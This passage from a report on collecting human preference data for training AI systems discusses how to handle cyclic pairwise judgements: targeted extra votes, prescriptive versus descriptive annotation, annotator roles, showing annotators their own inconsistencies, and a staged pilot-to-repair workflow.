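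The number of responses also affects the time per comparison. The lawyers compared only three answers per task and could reuse what they had read. With six answers, they would spread six readings over 15 comparisons, which could make each comparison quicker, but they might have to reread answers they had forgotten. If reading takes most of the time, sorting the answers saves less than a third of the total time, because the annotator has to read all six either way.

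### Extra votes where they matter

Some pairs need more votes than others. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether GPT-4o could identify these pairs in advance. People rated two responses to each of 100 prompts, as text or as speech, and each response received eight to ten ratings in each format. GPT-4o rated the same responses. The researchers divided the prompts into fifths by the gap between GPT-4o's average ratings of the two responses, then resampled the human ratings to see how often a single rater favored the same response as the full panel.

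| Gap between the AI ratings | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Widest fifth | 78% | 76% |
| Narrowest fifth | 49% | 52% |

The researchers suggest using two raters for each prompt in the widest fifth and three for the rest, which cuts the cost of rating the widest fifth by 33%. For 100 text prompts, the project would need 280 judgements instead of 300, an overall saving of about 7%. It could instead use the 20 saved judgements to add a fourth rater for each prompt in the narrowest fifth. The researchers tested this policy by resampling existing ratings, not by collecting new data under it.

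Extra votes on the closest pairs may not help much. A single rater agreed with the panel about as often as a coin toss would, and the panel's choice may have been partly due to chance. Even the average text rating from about nine raters had a reliability of only 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Recording a tie loses little when two responses are nearly equal in quality.

A project can also collect extra votes only where a cycle appears. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time and compare each pair in a triple once. Their answers form a cycle in 9% of triples. If the project collects two more votes on each pair in those triples, the average number of comparisons per triple rises from 3 to 3.54, an increase of 18%. Collecting three votes on every pair would take 9 comparisons per triple.

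The majority votes would then give the true ranking for 78% of the cyclic triples, compared with 30% for reversing one judgement at random. This method is a cheap way to resolve cycles, but accurate annotators are still needed because it never checks the further 18% of triples whose mistakes don't form a cycle.

### Whose judgement the data should record

Instructions that prevent cycles replace part of each annotator's judgement with the instruction writer's. Whether this is a loss depends on what the data is for.

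#### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two legitimate aims. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one view set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs this kind of data to train a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that projects that don't choose an aim get data that neither captures the range of opinion nor applies one view consistently.

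In one experiment, 60 people labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group of 20 gave their personal opinions, another followed detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% |
| Short definition | 72.5% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions, so telling people to apply a standard wasn't enough without detailed guidelines. The annotators judged tweets one at a time, which can't produce cycles, but the result suggests that detailed guidelines could prevent many cycles in pooled preferences. If annotators who are individually consistent produce a pooled cycle among three responses, on average at least a third of the votes on each pair must go against the majority. Agreement of 93.7% corresponds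 to a minority of about 3% if disagreement is spread evenly. A few difficult triples could still have much larger minorities, and a faulty rule would make annotators agree on a cycle.

The two aims call for different responses to a cycle. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need revision, so the project should look for the fault and can then repair the remaining errors. In descriptive annotation, a pooled cycle may accurately reflect people's opinions. Röttger and colleagues warn that combining the labels into one answer hides disagreement and may discard minority views, and repairing a pooled cycle carries the same risk.

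Descriptive data is also expensive to collect properly. Capturing a representative range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, while preference datasets often have between one and five. With so few votes, it is hard to tell a real division of opinion from chance differences in who answered.

#### Extending a view, giving evidence and holding authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the annotator's role more finely. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something other than the designers' view, either a fact or the opinions of a community. Under *authority*, they represent the public and so help decide how the system should behave, whether or not their answer is correct by some other standard.

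Applied to cycles, these roles suggest different remedies:

| Role | Suitable question | What to do about a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | Rewrite the policy, and overrule any answers that still contradict it |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which response is more accurate? | Use experts, collect more votes, and repair |
| Evidence about a community | Which response would most people find more offensive? | Correct individual slips, and keep the share of votes on each side |
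| Authority | Which response should the system give? | Follow a procedure chosen before the vote |

The authority role is the hardest to combine with repair. Coyne describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, but majority rule gives no answer when the pooled votes form a cycle. If the project team chooses an algorithm after seeing the votes, the team can choose the winner. Announcing the method and its tie-breaking rule in advance prevents this.

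The annotators' role also determines how a project should check their work. Comparing their answers with the designers' labels makes sense when the annotators are extending the designers' judgment, but it would distort evidence about a community. Coyne calls such conflicts within a project self-defeating. Lv and colleagues' protocol for comparing research reports arguably has this problem, because it lets annotators decide the weights but requires them to match the researchers' labels.

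Coyne recommends collecting data on different qualities separately, because one annotator role rarely suits them all. Designers may reasonably decide the tone of their own product, but judging medical accuracy requires expertise, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community. To guarantee an ordering, instructions must still specify how much each quality should count. If the designers set these weights, annotators extend the designers' view even where the instructions refer to the public's values.

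A project could instead ask a representative group to choose the weights and have trained annotators apply them. With two criteria, the relative weight is a single number. If the group members' preferences over that number are single-peaked, the median of their favourite weights can't lose a majority vote to any other weight. With three or more criteria, the group must choose at least two weights, and majority votes among the proposals can cycle again.

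Paid annotators may have little authority, since the company writes the questions and decides how to use the answers. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has none. A group might have some if the company selects it at random or to represent the population, and agrees to be bound by its decisions. Coyne warns that a company can shift responsibility onto annotators while keeping control of the result. Repair adds to this risk. If software reverses a 4–3 majority, the company shouldn't describe the resulting order simply as what people preferred.

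### Showing annotators their own cycles

Projects can also show annotators the conflict in their answers and let them resolve it. This leaves the decision with the person who made the judgements, who can reread the responses.

The analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, makes checking and revising inconsistent comparisons a standard step. People compare options in pairs and rate how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, A should be six times as good as C. A consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this pattern. It is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and averages about 1 for random ones. If the ratio is above 0.1, the usual advice is to revise the comparisons.

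This test is stricter than a check for cycles. Any cycle among three options gives a ratio above 0.4, but so do some answers that rank the options without a cycle and exaggerate or understate the differences. A fixed pass mark also encourages people to adjust their answers until they pass, whether or not the new answers are closer to what they think.

#### Do people regard cycles as mistakes?

Nielsen and Rehbeck provide the best-known evidence on how people respond to such conflicts. Participants choosing between lotteries for real money could have some of their choices made according to a consistency rule, such as transitivity. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but they broke the rules they had accepted about as often as those they had declined. This suggests that telling annotators to be consistent won't achieve much, even if they agree that they should be.

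The researchers then showed participants each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

- In 47% of cases, they changed their choices to fit the rule.
- In 13%, they gave up the rule.
- In just over a third, they left the conflict in place.

Participants may have changed their answers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". People accepted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But the check can't rule out that people recognised which rules a researcher would consider sensible. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that this method and its main alternative both involve some "education" or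 "preaching".

The percentages above also combine six different rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule, comparing how often people revised their choices to fit a real rule and to fit its reversed version. The real rule had a reliable advantage in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, and the other was the rule that someone who chooses an option from three should still choose it when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second rule on 451 new participants and found the same pattern with smaller effects. They collected no new data on transitivity.

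The evidence therefore gives some support to showing people their cycles, but it comes from lotteries, which are simpler to compare than AI responses.

#### Asking without suggesting an answer

Reversing any one of the three preferences removes a three-way cycle, so a hurried annotator can remove it without reconsidering the responses. A neutral screen would show all three responses and all three preferences, without highlighting the preference that an algorithm would reverse. Annotators could change a preference, declare a tie, report that the criteria conflict, or leave their preferences unchanged.

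The project could also show annotators some consistent triples in the same way. If they changed those answers about as often as the inconsistent ones, the screen itself would probably be causing many of the changes. Another useful check is whether revised answers agree better than the originals with other people's independent judgements.

If 9% of triples are cyclic and annotators take as long over each pair as they did the first time, asking them again about the pairs in those triples adds about 9% to the cost. Collecting two new votes on each of these pairs would add twice as much. But a second answer from the same person isn't an independent vote, because they can see their first answer and may want to defend it.

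Asking again doesn't suit a pooled cycle in which every annotator is consistent, because pressing them to change would only produce conformity.

### A sequence for using both remedies

The order of the steps matters, because repairing cycles too early can hide their cause.

1. **Run a pilot with all pairs.** Three annotators could compare every pair among four responses to 30 prompts. The responses should be as similar in quality as those in the main dataset. Repeating a tenth of the comparisons later, with the responses in the opposite order, brings the total to 594 comparisons, or about 19 hours at the JudgmentBench median.
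2. **Find the cause.** The pilot contains 360 triples from individual annotators. If 9% are cyclic, that is about 32 cycles, few enough for someone to read them all. The project should look for cycles that several annotators share, answers that change on repetition, and majorities that conflict although each person is consistent. A short interview can reveal whether annotators read a criterion differently or disagree about its importance.
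3. **Rewrite the instructions.** Rules based on gaps between responses should become points or fixed bands, and ambiguous criteria need definitions. If the pilot reveals a difference in values, the project has to decide whose judgement it wants before it changes anything. New annotators should then repeat the pilot, because the original ones may remember their answers.
4. **Ask annotators again.** During the main collection, the project can return individual cycles to the people who produced them, on a neutral screen. Including some complete triples throughout the main collection also shows whether the cycle rate rises as annotators tire or the prompts change.
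5. **Repair what remains.** Extra votes should go first to pairs in unresolved cycles. An algorithm can then overrule the fewest votes, and the project should report how many it overruled. Where the votes are almost equal, a tie may be more accurate than a forced order. If the data is meant to describe a range of opinion, the project should keep the vote shares and skip this step for pooled cycles.
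6. **Keep the raw data.** The record should include every vote before and after revision, an anonymous code for the annotator, the order in which the responses appeared, and the version of the instructions. If annotators gave scores or named the guideline they used, the project should keep those too. It can then try another repair method, or identify which comparisons it has to collect again after a change in the rule.
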